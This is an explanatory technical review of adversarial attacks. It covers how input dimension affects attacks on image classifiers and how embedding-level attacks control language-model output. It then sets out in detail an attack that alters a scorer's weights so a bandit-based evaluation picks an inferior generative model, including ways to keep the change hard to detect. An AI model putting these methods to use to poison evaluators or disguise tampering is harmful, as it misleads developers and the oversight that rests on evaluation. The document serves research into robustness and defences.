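Shafahi and colleagues show this with handwritten digits. They enlarged each image by copying every pixel into a b × b block, and proved that the length of the change needed to fool even the best possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The change per pixel stays the same, as in the last column of the table. Networks with adversarial training followed this rule closely, while ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew. CIFAR-10 photos, which have 3,072 dimensions, were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions, with or without adversarial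 training, so the content of the images mattered more than their dimension.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is "concentrated", meaning that nearly all of it fits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension d. Later work calls this "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Localisation isn't enough by itself, because two classes could occupy the same small region. A robust classifier does exist if each class has its own such region and the regions barely overlap even after expanding by twice the attacker's limit.

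One of their examples shows how this avoids the earlier bound. On a sphere of radius 1, the first class is placed around a chosen point so that its distances from the point are uniform between 0 and 0.1, which makes its density rise without limit towards the point. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If the classifier puts its boundary at distance 0.1 from the point, a change of length 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across, in any dimension. Nearly all of the second class is much farther from the boundary. The result proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general way to find one.

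Measurements on real images also suggest that concentration isn't the main problem. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched for an error region that left as few CIFAR-10 images as possible within an attacker's reach. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, they found a region that left more than 93% of images safe, up from about 82% in the best earlier estimate. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already found that trained classifiers are usually far less robust than such estimates allow. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that these measurements don't give a realistic limit on robustness because they ignore the images' labels, so a classifier's real errors might not fit into the region that the search finds. *From Approximation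 to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, restates the sphere bound and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical attacks by itself.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Comparing digits with photos mixes up dimension and content. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, separated them by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three sets:

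- VegSeed has 4,500 photos of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photos of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to name which of ten generators made each one.

They first measured localisation by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary. They report λ = −ln(volume)/d, so the geometric mean of the box's widths across its d dimensions is exp(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the mean width fell from 0.45 to about 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

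Part of this rise may be an artefact. The classes had too few pictures, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of the largest images. A box around so few points will be too thin in some directions. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values. With a density of exp(λd), Shafahi's bound is uninformative in high dimensions unless the mean squared error exceeds about λ/π. Even at λ = 0.80, the bound would be useful only for attacks that typically change each pixel value by half its full range. The measurements don't show whether the classes are also far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

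They then attacked 192 classifiers, 64 for each set of pictures. Each group of 64 covered four architectures (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP) at each of the four sizes, with ordinary training alone or with adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising added. For each picture a classifier labeled correctly, a gradient attack searched for the smallest change that altered the answer. The researchers recorded the mean squared error within which the attack succeeded on 90% of these pictures.

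The table gives this error for the most robust model at each size. It also gives the equivalent total length, √(d × error), where d is three times the side length squared.

| Pictures | Unit | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared error (millionths) | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed | Total length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared error (millionths) | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
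| Food-30 | Total length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared error (millionths) | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |
| ResynthDB | Total length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

As the number of dimensions rose 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared error fell about 15-fold for VegSeed, 6-fold for Food-30 and 22-fold for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as dimension rises, but the total length of the perturbation grew by factors of 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3. The length would have fallen only if the error had dropped more than 39-fold. These results lie between the middle column of the first table, where the length would have stayed constant, and the last column, where it would have grown 6.25-fold.

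For VegSeed, the most robust model is an EfficientNet at the smallest size and a ResNet-50 at the others, which may explain the dip at 128 × 128. For Food-30, it is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every size, so that row is the cleanest comparison.

Some models became easier to fool by every measure. On ResynthDB, the total length of the change needed to fool the model fell for seven of the 16 combinations of architecture and training, including a drop from 0.94 to 0.32 for a MobileNet with adversarial training. It fell for none of them on Food-30. Recognising an image generator probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces. Larger images preserve more of these traces, and a small change can imitate or erase them.

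On Food-30, adversarial training had a larger effect than resolution but didn't remove the effect of resolution. As resolution rose, the mean squared error needed to fool the model fell 7.8-fold for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 5.6-fold for an adversarially trained one. Fooling the adversarially trained model at 400 × 400 still took four times the mean squared error needed to fool the ordinary model at 64 × 64.

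### Class-targeted attacks on the same pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also asked how much longer a perturbation must be to produce one particular wrong label. They prove that if each class has a limited density, the extra length is at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), where V is the smallest share of the cube that the classifier gives to any label. For 15 equal shares, this bound is 0.93. If the mean squared error of the basic attack is fixed, its length grows with √d, so the extra length becomes negligible by comparison as d increases. But their own localisation results contradict the limited-density assumption, so the theorem can't explain what happened in the experiments.

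In the experiments on 64 × 64 VegSeed images, a class-targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of an ordinary attack, averaged over target labels. At 400 × 400, the ratio fell to 2.3. For the hardest label, it fell from 6.3 to 3.2. On Food-30, the average ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 × 128 but was 3.9 at the largest size.

The absolute gap in mean squared error shrank for all three sets, but this also depends on the unit. Measured as total length, the gap fell from 2.7 to 2.3 for VegSeed but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 for Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 for ResynthDB.

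### From classifiers to image scorers

For small attacks on an image scorer, the length of the score's gradient replaces ‖w‖, so the effect of dimension depends on how that length and the score gap change. If a developer replaces a 224 × 224 scorer with a 448 × 448 one and the gradient length and score gap stay the same, the attacker needs a perturbation of the same total length. Because the larger image has four times as many pixels, that perturbation requires half the change per pixel.

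The size of the score gap an attacker must close can easily matter more than the resolution. In the 2026 experiments, raising the resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 reduced the typical change needed per pixel value by factors of 2.4 to 4.7, whereas a score gap ten times smaller needs a change ten times smaller at any resolution. The class-targeted results matter mainly when the attacker needs one exact grade from a judge. Changes to the evaluator's weights, rather than its input, need a separate analysis.

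The CLIP classifier in the 2026 study first resized every picture to 224 × 224. A CLIP-based scorer that does the same always receives 150,528 numbers, but the size of the submitted picture still affects how much control the attacker has. A 64 × 64 picture gives the attacker 12,288 numbers to change, and resizing stretches the changes into smooth patterns, while a 400 × 400 picture can contain finer patterns. On Food-30, the error needed to fool the ordinary CLIP classifier fell 6.5-fold between these two sizes, while the total length of the change rose from 0.22 to 0.54.

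Ordinary image files also limit how small a change can be, because they store each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 400 × 400 on ResynthDB needed a typical change of 0.0002 per value, about a seventeenth of a step. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary file can't make changes that small. Changing about 1,600 of the 480,000 values by a full step gives a change of the same total length, but it may not have the same effect.

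### What counts as dimension in text

In text, the number of editable tokens and the number of alternatives for each take the place of the input dimension d. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each editable token gives an attacker about 16 bits of choice, so 20 tokens give about 310 bits. A 224 × 224 colour image with 8-bit values gives about 1.2 million bits, as much as roughly 77,000 tokens.

Embedding width, the number of coordinates the model uses to represent each token, would matter directly only if the attacker could set those coordinates. Fort (2023) tested this kind of access in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Fort used gradients to optimise a change to the internal vectors of the first few tokens, and measured how many tokens of a random target text this could make the model produce exactly, with a 50% success rate.

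The number of output tokens the attack could control grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose vectors Fort controlled. Controlling half of a vector's coordinates had about the same effect as halving the number of input tokens. In Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 coordinates, controlling one input token's vector was enough to control about 24 output tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, with 2,048 coordinates, it was enough to control about 128. Across the Pythia models, the attack used between 15 and 24 coordinates per output token. Microsoft's Phi-1 also has 2,048 coordinates but required 48 per output token, so the number of coordinates isn't the only factor.

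In Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to force one output token, so changing a token's vector gave about 200 times as much control as replacing the token. Most of this difference arises because a vector has more bits to change than a token. The vector attack used about 22 bits of input for each bit of output, and the token attack used about eight. Fort concludes that splitting text into tokens is a powerful defence because it leaves the attacker so few dimensions.

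Fort tested only small, old models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and didn't limit the size of the changes to the vectors. The experiments therefore measure how much output an attacker can control, not how small a successful change can be. Evaluators also have far less output to control, since a choice between two answers is only one bit. At eight bits of input per bit of output, one token chosen freely by the attacker would be more than enough to control that choice. This is only a rough guide, because Fort didn't test outputs that small.

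Fort also points out that models that read images and text insert each image as vectors among the text tokens. An attacker doesn't set those vectors directly but can adjust them by changing the image's pixels. Image scorers built on large language models, such as Arena's, may therefore be more vulnerable to attacks through the images they score than text-only judges are to attacks through text.

A longer response gives the attacker more positions to edit. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that when an input consists of n independent blocks, changing a number proportional to √n is enough to reach an error from almost any starting point. Shafahi and colleagues give an explicit bound for pixels that also applies to other independent blocks. If the evaluator is wrong on a share a of inputs, changing k blocks can reach an error from all but a share exp(−k²/n)/a of inputs. With a = 1% and tokens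 as the blocks, reaching an error from 99% of inputs takes at most 61 changes out of 400 tokens, or 607 out of 40,000. The maximum number of edits needed rises tenfold, but falls from 15% to 1.5% as a share of the response.

Words in real text depend heavily on one another, so these numbers are only illustrative. They still show why the unit used to measure an attack's size matters for text as well. A longer response makes the attack easier to hide if readers or filters notice the proportion of strange words, but it can increase the total effort required if each edit takes work.

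## How can a small change to an evaluator's weights redirect a ranking?

Some developers use a bandit algorithm to compare generative models. The algorithm decides which model to sample next based on the scores so far. An attacker who knows which stored outputs the algorithm will receive can steer the algorithm towards a worse model by making a small change to the scorer's weights.

### Finding the best generator with few samples

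In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. The player has a limited number of pulls and tries to use most of them on the best machine. In model evaluation, each arm is a generative model, each pull produces an output, and the evaluator's score is the payout.

The main attraction of online evaluation is that it needs fewer images. Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models*, note that the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of image generators, usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 images per model. Their method instead requests a few images at a time, mostly from the model that looks best so far. They measure waste as regret, the total gap over all steps between the best model's score and the chosen model's score.

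Researchers use the same idea for text. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) look for the best language model on a benchmark without running every model on every question. The method in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) first tests all the models on the same few items, then uses the rest of a fixed evaluation budget where it helps the ranking most.

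Always sampling the model with the highest average so far is risky. As Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026) explain in *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, an unlucky early score can put a good model behind, and the algorithm may then stop collecting the data that would correct the mistake. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It samples each model once and then, after t rounds, picks the model i with the largest value of

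average score of i + √(2 ln t / N_i)

where N_i is the number of outputs it has seen from that model. The bonus shrinks as a model gets more samples and grows slowly while the model is neglected.

Suppose the first three images from generator A score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, and the first three from generator B score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Rounds 1 and 2 take one image from each generator. The next four rounds go as follows.

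| Round | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Choice and new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 + 1.18 = 2.08 | 0.60 + 1.18 = 1.78 | A, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.70 + 1.05 = 1.75 | 0.60 + 1.48 = 2.08 | B, 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.70 + 1.18 = 1.88 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | A, 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.70 + 1.04 = 1.74 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | B, 0.5 |

B wins round 6 despite its lower average because UCB has sampled fewer of its images. Over hundreds of rounds, the bonuses shrink and A gets most of the samples. UCB makes no random choices, so the same images in the same order, with the same scores, always produce the same decisions. An attacker who has the images can therefore predict every round.

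### Earlier attacks altered the rewards

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who intercepts each reward and lowers it whenever the algorithm picks any arm except the attacker's target. The algorithm soon stops picking the other arms, so the total alteration grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the target's rewards instead would require far more alteration, because the attacker would have to change the reward in nearly every round. In one simulation, the algorithm picked an inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with the attack and 6 without it. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, considered an attacker who edits a stored log of rewards once. The attacker can find the smallest edit that makes the algorithm choose the target next by solving a quadratic program, which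 minimises the edit's squared length under linear constraints. With five arms and 1,000 logged rewards, the edits that made the UCB algorithm choose the target had less than 2% of the L2 length of the rewards.

### How a choice becomes a linear constraint

Hosseini and colleagues use the same kind of program to attack the scorer. Their attacker knows the logged images, the order in which the bandit algorithm will receive them, the selection rule and the number of rounds. The attacker changes only the scorer's weights, before the algorithm runs.

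Take a linear scorer w·x, and let the attacker replace w with w + δ. Suppose the attacker wants generator i to beat generator j in some round. Let m_i and m_j be the averages of the image vectors seen so far from each. UCB puts i ahead of j if

(w + δ)·m_i + √(2 ln t / N_i) > (w + δ)·m_j + √(2 ln t / N_j)

If the attacker has already decided what the algorithm should pick in every earlier round, then the counts and the averages are known numbers, and only δ is unknown. Rearranging gives

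δ·(m_i − m_j) > √(2 ln t) × (1/√N_j − 1/√N_i) − w·(m_i − m_j)

The right-hand side is the deficit that i has to make up, and the left-hand side is how much the new weights favour i.

Suppose the attacker in the example wants B to win round 5. Each generator has two images by then, so the bonuses cancel and B is behind by 0.2. The weight change δ must therefore satisfy δ·(m_B − m_A) > 0.2, and the shortest δ that does so points along m_B − m_A. If that difference has length 10, δ must be just over 0.02 long.

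Making B win round 6 as well is harder. B would then have three images to A's two, so A's bonus would exceed B's by 0.23 and B would need an advantage of 0.43. The same δ has to satisfy both constraints. If the attacker also cares about rounds 3 and 4, δ has to satisfy the constraints for those rounds too, because the new weights rescore the images that decided them.

Each constraint rules out half of all possible changes, and the attacker looks for the shortest δ that satisfies them all. This problem has a single best solution, and standard software finds it quickly. The paper proves, under mild conditions on the images, that such a δ almost always exists if the scorer has more weights than there are constraints.

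### Three versions of the attack

The versions differ in how much of the algorithm's behaviour the attacker dictates. For five generators and 100 rounds, the numbers of constraints are:

| Version | What the attacker demands | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Full-trajectory | A chosen generator in every round | 380 |
| Trajectory-free | Never the best generator after its first image | 95 |
| Online score-aware | The same, with constraints added only when needed | Far fewer than 95 |

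The full-trajectory attack has to make the chosen generator beat all four others in each of the 95 rounds after the first five. The trajectory-free attack only has to make one inferior generator beat the best generator in each of those rounds, and the inferior generators take turns in that role. It therefore has a quarter as many constraints, which cuts the computation to about a sixteenth when the scorer has many more weights than there are constraints.

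With three or more generators, this saving may let one that is neither the stand-in nor the best win a round. The counts used in later constraints are then wrong, so satisfying the constraints no longer guarantees the result. The attacker can check for this by running the bandit algorithm on the log with the altered weights.

The online score-aware attack goes through the log one round at a time and acts only when the best generator is about to win. It then adds one constraint that puts the runner-up ahead and solves the program again. In tests with 10 to 100,000 rounds, the number of constraints grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This fits the slow growth of a neglected generator's bonus, which rises from 2.1 at round 10 to only 4.8 at round 100,000. Each new δ also changes the scores of earlier images, so a replay with the final weights can differ from the simulated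 history. Hosseini and colleagues leave a full theoretical analysis of this version open.

If the best generator never gets a second turn, its average is the score of one image, so the attacker only has to lower that image's score. The required drop is large, however. With three generators, the neglected one has a UCB bonus of 3.0 by round 100 and the others have about 0.4, so its image has to score about 2.6 below their averages. If scores can only range from 0 to 1, no choice of weights can create that gap, and UCB will eventually return to the best generator, though an attacker could still make those returns rare.

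### The approximation for neural networks

A neural network's score isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, but for a small change δ to its weights θ,

score with θ + δ ≈ score with θ + g(x)·δ

where g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The same quadratic program then works, with average gradients in place of the average image vectors and the network's existing scores in place of w·m.

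Hosseini and colleagues justify this linear approximation with neural tangent kernel theory, which shows that networks with random initial weights behave more like linear functions of those weights as their layers get wider. Training changes a scorer's weights from their initial values, so the theory doesn't directly cover a trained scorer. The approximation still holds for any smooth network if the change to its weights is small enough, but how small depends on the network.

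In tests over 100 rounds on networks with one hidden layer, the attack reached 100% success only when the layer had more than about 750 neurons. In a narrower network, the solver can satisfy every constraint in the approximation while the real scores still come out in the wrong order.

### Results on synthetic and real images

On synthetic data, all three versions of the attack succeeded 100% of the time against both linear scorers and neural networks, and the online score-aware version was by far the fastest. The networks had learned to reproduce a linear score, which makes them an easier case than a scorer trained on human preferences. With three generators and 100 rounds, both the L2 and L∞ norms of δ fell as the input dimension rose, and the online score-aware attack came closer to the shortest possible change.

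For the test on real images, Hosseini and colleagues used five image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3, Kandinsky 3 and Openjourney. They ran each generator on 30 prompts from a public benchmark, using random seeds 1 to 100 for each prompt, which produced 15,000 images. The scorers were ImageReward and an aesthetic model from LAION, an open-data organisation. The attack changed only a small subset of each scorer's weights.

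The success rate was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of the prompts, or about 24 of 30. With so few prompts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. In one example with the aesthetic model, UCB settled on Stable Diffusion 3 before the attack and Openjourney after it.

The attack worked about as well on a scorer with random weights, which had learned nothing about images, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in what ImageReward or the aesthetic model learned. It seems to work on any scorer with enough adjustable weights to fit the logged images.

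The attack also reached 100% success on synthetic data against two other selection rules, explore-then-commit and ε-greedy. Explore-then-commit samples each generator a fixed number of times (five in the experiment), then keeps the one with the highest average. This rule makes only one decision, so the attacker needs only one constraint. ε-greedy usually picks the generator with the highest average but sometimes picks at random. No change to the weights can prevent a random pick of the best generator, so the 100% figure presumably excludes those rounds.

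Two bandit algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards also failed every time. With 1,000-dimensional inputs, a weight change of length about 0.3 defeated Fast–Slow, and one of about 0.2 defeated a version of UCB that trims extreme scores before averaging. Trimming helps when a few rewards are wrong, but altered weights can shift all of a generator's scores together. Hosseini and colleagues call these changes small, but if the weight vector w has length 1, as their theorems assume, a change of 0.3 is 30% of its length and typically changes each weight by about 30% of its size.

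### What the random-noise control can show

Hosseini and colleagues also changed the weights at random. The success rate was about 25% with no change and stayed near 25% as the random changes grew, even when they were longer than the targeted one. The √d argument predicts that the rate would stay flat for random changes of moderate length. But a 25% success rate with unchanged weights is odd, and the paper never defines the success rate.

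The 25% could be the share of rounds in which the algorithm picks something other than the best generator. Some of those picks are ordinary exploration. If each of five generators had a fixed score, with the best one ahead by 1, UCB would still spend about 20 of the first 100 rounds on the other four. On this reading, the original 25% was not a sign of failure, and the attack adds 75 percentage points to it.

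The 25% figure could instead be the share of runs that end with the wrong winner. In that case, the evaluation was already failing a quarter of the time because the generators were too similar or 100 rounds were too few. Third, success could mean matching a prescribed sequence of choices. With four equally common generators, an unrelated sequence would match in 25% of rounds by chance.

The results for real images suggest that the rate was counted over rounds rather than runs. Each prompt has one log, and UCB always makes the same choices on it, so a rate counted over runs would be either 0% or 100% for each prompt unless the researchers varied the log's order. They report the rate without an attack only for the noise experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the 90–100% rate on real images is due to the attack.

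The line also can't stay flat as the random change grows. A random change much longer than w would outweigh the original scores, and the best of five generators would then lose about four times out of five. A more informative control would apply the δ computed for one log to new images from the same generators. If success fell back to 25%, the attack would have fitted particular images without changing which generator the scorer prefers overall. The paper's defence, which shuffles part of the log, is a limited version of that test.

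### Who could carry out the attack

The attacker must know the log and get someone to load an altered scorer. Hosseini and colleagues argue that the second condition makes their attack more realistic than earlier ones, which require access to the server where the bandit algorithm runs. In their attack, the attacker can publish a modified scorer and wait for someone to download it. Poisoned training data can also alter a scorer's weights, but much less precisely.

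Knowing the log is the harder condition for an attacker to meet. An outsider could still largely recreate the log in the experiment, because it came from public prompts, downloadable generators and seeds 1 to 100. Public benchmarks with fixed outputs are the most exposed. A private set of images would prevent the attacker from writing down the constraints.

A complete log also reduces the need for a bandit algorithm. Hu and colleagues save money by not generating images from weak models, but the log already contains those images. The remaining reasons to use a bandit algorithm are to score fewer images and, as Hosseini and colleagues mention, to compare bandit algorithms or tune their settings. Someone who only wants the best generator could score all 500 images for a prompt and compare each generator's average. This would include 99 images from the best generator that a successful trajectory-free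 attack prevents the bandit algorithm from sampling.

The method also assumes that each image gets its own score, so these constraints don't apply directly to the Fréchet distance, which compares whole sets of images. Dibaei Nia and Farnia point out that the best answer under scores that reward diversity is often a mixture of generators. They found that dropping the UCB bonus sped up the search for that mixture.

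*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with less access, who can only add fake records, such as five-star reviews, before a recommendation system starts running. Each record must be a valid rating, and the attacker tries to use as few as possible. Genuine ratings then arrive and dilute the fake ones. If the target's true ratings are close to the bottom of the scale, the number of fake records needed to make it win all T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), and about two-thirds of the records in the smallest successful attack praise the target. Altering the scorer avoids this dilution, because the altered scorer also scores everything that arrives later. But the constraints used to alter it cover only the logged images, so they don't guarantee how it will score new ones.

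### When the size of the change matters

Hosseini and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible. Their evidence is a three-dimensional plot showing that δ doesn't simply point opposite to w, which has little to do with whether anyone would notice the change. A small change matters in attacks on images because people look at the picture, but nobody inspects a scorer's weights by eye.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal a change to the weights, because changing a single bit almost certainly changes the code. It catches a δ of length 0.0001 as easily as one of length 100. The check requires a trusted checksum for the original, which signed files can supply. It doesn't help if the attacker is the original publisher or presents the altered file as a new fine-tuned version.

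The size of a change matters when someone compares the weights numerically and tolerates small differences. Storing weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds each one by up to 0.4%. A 30% change would stand out, while a change smaller than 0.4% could be mistaken for rounding or erased by it.

Keeping a weight change δ small also limits its side effects, because the score of an image x can't move by more than ‖δ‖ ‖x‖. But the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. Doubling every weight of a linear scorer is a change as long as w itself, yet it leaves the ranking of images the same. In the bit-flip experiments, reversing the signs of two weights was enough to ruin a language model with 30 billion parameters.

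A better measure of stealth for an evaluator is how often the altered scorer agrees with the original on images outside the log. If a linear scorer has a weight vector w of length 1, and the coordinates of the image vectors are independent and follow a bell curve, then a change of length 0.3 at right angles to w would reverse the order of about 9% of pairs of images from the same generator. Someone with the original scorer and a few hundred pairs would notice, but someone with only human ratings might not, because most of the reversed pairs would have similar scores.

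An attacker can also optimise for this kind of stealth directly, by minimising the average of (δ·x)² over a collection of ordinary images instead of the length of δ, under the same constraints. This is still a quadratic program. If the coordinates are independent and vary equally, as the paper's theorem on attack size assumes, the two goals give nearly the same answer. But the features of real images are often strongly correlated, which leaves directions in which ordinary images hardly differ. A large change to the weights along those directions would barely affect the scores of ordinary images, so a test on such images could miss it, though comparing the weights would reveal it immediately.

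## Why does the weight attack get cheaper with dimension, and when does it not?

The weight attack gets easier with dimension when each added coordinate brings new random noise, because the attacker can exploit chance differences among the logged images. These added coordinates don't help an attacker who needs to change how the scorer ranks new images. They also help much less when the log is large compared with the dimension, or when the scorer's input vectors have a fixed length.

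### The two theorems

Hosseini and colleagues prove two results about the full-trajectory attack, which controls the bandit algorithm's choice in every round after the first K. Here K is the number of generators, T is the number of rounds and d is the dimension of a linear scorer's input vector.

If d exceeds the number of constraints, (T − K)(K − 1), the existence theorem guarantees with probability 1 that some weight change δ satisfies them all. The theorem assumes that the attacker fixes the target sequence in advance, that the images are independent, and that each generator's images vary in every direction.

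The length theorem limits how long the shortest such δ can be. It also assumes that the coordinates vary independently with variance 1, that the scorer's weight vector w has length 1, and that no generator gets many more than T/K of the samples. The best generator's average score is 1 and the others' is 0. With high probability,

‖δ‖ ≤ C × √(T³ ln T ln d / (K d))

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For fixed T and K, the bound falls almost as fast as 1/√d.

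With T = 100, K = 3, d = 1,000 and C = 1, the bound is about 103 times the length of w. It doesn't fall below the length of w until d reaches about 26 million. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how fast the required change shrinks as d grows, but not that the change is small.

The measured changes were far smaller, about 0.3 and 0.2 for the two corruption-resistant bandit algorithms at d = 1,000. Some of those tests ran for 1,000 rounds, and the bound for that many rounds with K = 3 is about 4,000.

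A direct estimate for ordinary UCB comes much closer. Suppose the attacker only wants to keep UCB from returning to the best of three generators within 100 rounds. The score of that generator's single image must be about 2.6 below the others' averages to offset its UCB bonus. The score starts about 1 above them, so it must fall by about 3.6. The image's vector has a length of about √1,001, or 32, so a δ of length 3.6/32 = 0.11 in the opposite direction is enough.

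### A gap in the proof

The existence proof relies on the constraint vectors being linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. With three or more generators, the vectors are no longer independent once the attacker dictates two rounds.

Suppose generator A has to win two rounds in a row against B and C. A's average changes from A₁ to A₂ after the first win, while the other two averages stay the same. The four constraint vectors are A₁ − B, A₁ − C, A₂ − B and A₂ − C. Subtracting the second from the first gives C − B, and so does subtracting the fourth from the third. Each vector is therefore a linear combination of the other three, whatever the images look like.

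The problem grows with the number of rounds. The decisions up to round T depend on only T − 1 images, and each image creates one new running average. Every constraint vector is a difference between two of these averages, so the vectors span at most T − 2 dimensions. With T = 100 and K = 3, 194 constraint vectors span at most 98 dimensions.

### A repair

The attack still exists because the constraints never contradict each other. When a generator wins a round, it produces a new image, and a new running average replaces the old one. Each running average therefore has to win at most once, in the last round where it appears, and lose every round before that.

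The attacker can therefore choose the averages by working backwards from the last round. The attacker first gives the averages that never have to win any value, such as 0, then sets the winner of round T high enough to beat its rivals in that round, then does the same for round T − 1, and so on. Each winner's rivals already have fixed values when the attacker reaches it, so a high enough value always exists.

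For example, suppose the attacker wants UCB to pick C, C and B in rounds 4 to 6, after one image from each of A, B and C. This puts six constraints on the scores of five images. Working backwards gives scores of 0 for A's image, 0.1 for B's, and 0.2, 1.2 and −1.4 for C's three images. C's running average is then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.

| Round | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | C: average + bonus | Choice |
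|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 0.1 + 1.48 = 1.58 | 0.2 + 1.48 = 1.68 | C |
| 5 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.1 + 1.67 = 1.77 | 0.7 + 1.18 = 1.88 | C |
| 6 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | 0.1 + 1.79 = 1.89 | 0 + 1.04 = 1.04 | B |

The attacker then needs a δ that produces these scores. Only the differences between scores matter, so such a δ exists whenever the T − 1 image vectors are in general position, which requires d ≥ T − 2. This is weaker than the original requirement. With T = 100, it is 98 dimensions for any number of generators, compared with 194 for three and 380 for five.

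The length theorem has the same gap. Its proof divides the size of the score deficits by the smallest singular value of the constraint matrix, which measures how close the constraint vectors are to being dependent. If the vectors are dependent, this value is 0 and the bound is infinite. The proof also uses an eigenvalue where it needs a singular value, but this changes the result by at most a factor of two.

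The 1/√d rate still holds if the noise is Gaussian. The attacker can restrict δ to directions perpendicular to the K generators' mean vectors, which removes only K dimensions. The T − 1 images then form a matrix of pure noise whose smallest singular value is close to √d when d is much larger than T. The score changes the attacker needs depend on T and K but not on d, so the length of δ falls as 1/√d. This argument doesn't reproduce the paper's formula for how the length depends on T and K.

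That formula also doesn't cover the obvious attack goal of making one inferior generator win every round. That generator would get nearly all the samples instead of T/K, and the paper's method would then give a bound K times larger.

"Probability 1" also assumes that the data are continuous. Discrete data can vary in every direction and still produce dependent vectors by chance. Tikhomirov (2018), in *Singularity of random Bernoulli matrices*, proved that n random vectors with n coordinates, each +1 or −1, are linearly dependent with probability (1/2 + o(1))ⁿ, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. This probability is negligible for n = 1,000. Duplicate images are a more realistic problem, because no change to the weights can give two identical images different scores.

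### One constraint and two generators

A simpler case shows why the attack needs a smaller change to the weights as the dimension d grows. Suppose generators A and B have each produced N logged images, so their UCB bonuses cancel. Their mean vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and each coordinate of each image has independent noise with variance 1. The scorer's weight vector w equals A's mean, so A's images score 1 on average and B's score 0. Hosseini and colleagues trained their synthetic scorers on the same kind of target, the inner product of an image with the best generator's mean.

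As before, the shortest δ that puts B ahead points along m_B − m_A, the difference between the averages of the logged images. Its length is the gap divided by the length of m_B − m_A.

The true means are √2 apart, so they contribute 2 to the squared length of the difference. Averaging N images reduces the noise in each coordinate to a variance of 1/N, and subtracting one average from the other doubles this to 2/N. Over d coordinates, the noise adds 2d/N. For the expected gap of 1, the cost is therefore

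1 / √(2 + 2d/N)

The table gives the size of the weight change the attack needs and how far that change moves the expected gap between new images from A and B. A shift of 1 would close the gap.

| Logged images per generator (N) | Cost at d = 1,000 | Shift on new images at d = 1,000 | Cost at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
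| No limit | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

With five images per generator, the attack closes the gap in the log, but 99.5% of the gap remains on new images. Nearly all of the attack's effect comes from noise in those ten images. Hosseini and colleagues point to the same cause, explaining that averages of about T/K images are unstable when d is much larger than T/K. Their test against explore-then-commit, with one constraint and five images per generator, is close to the first row.

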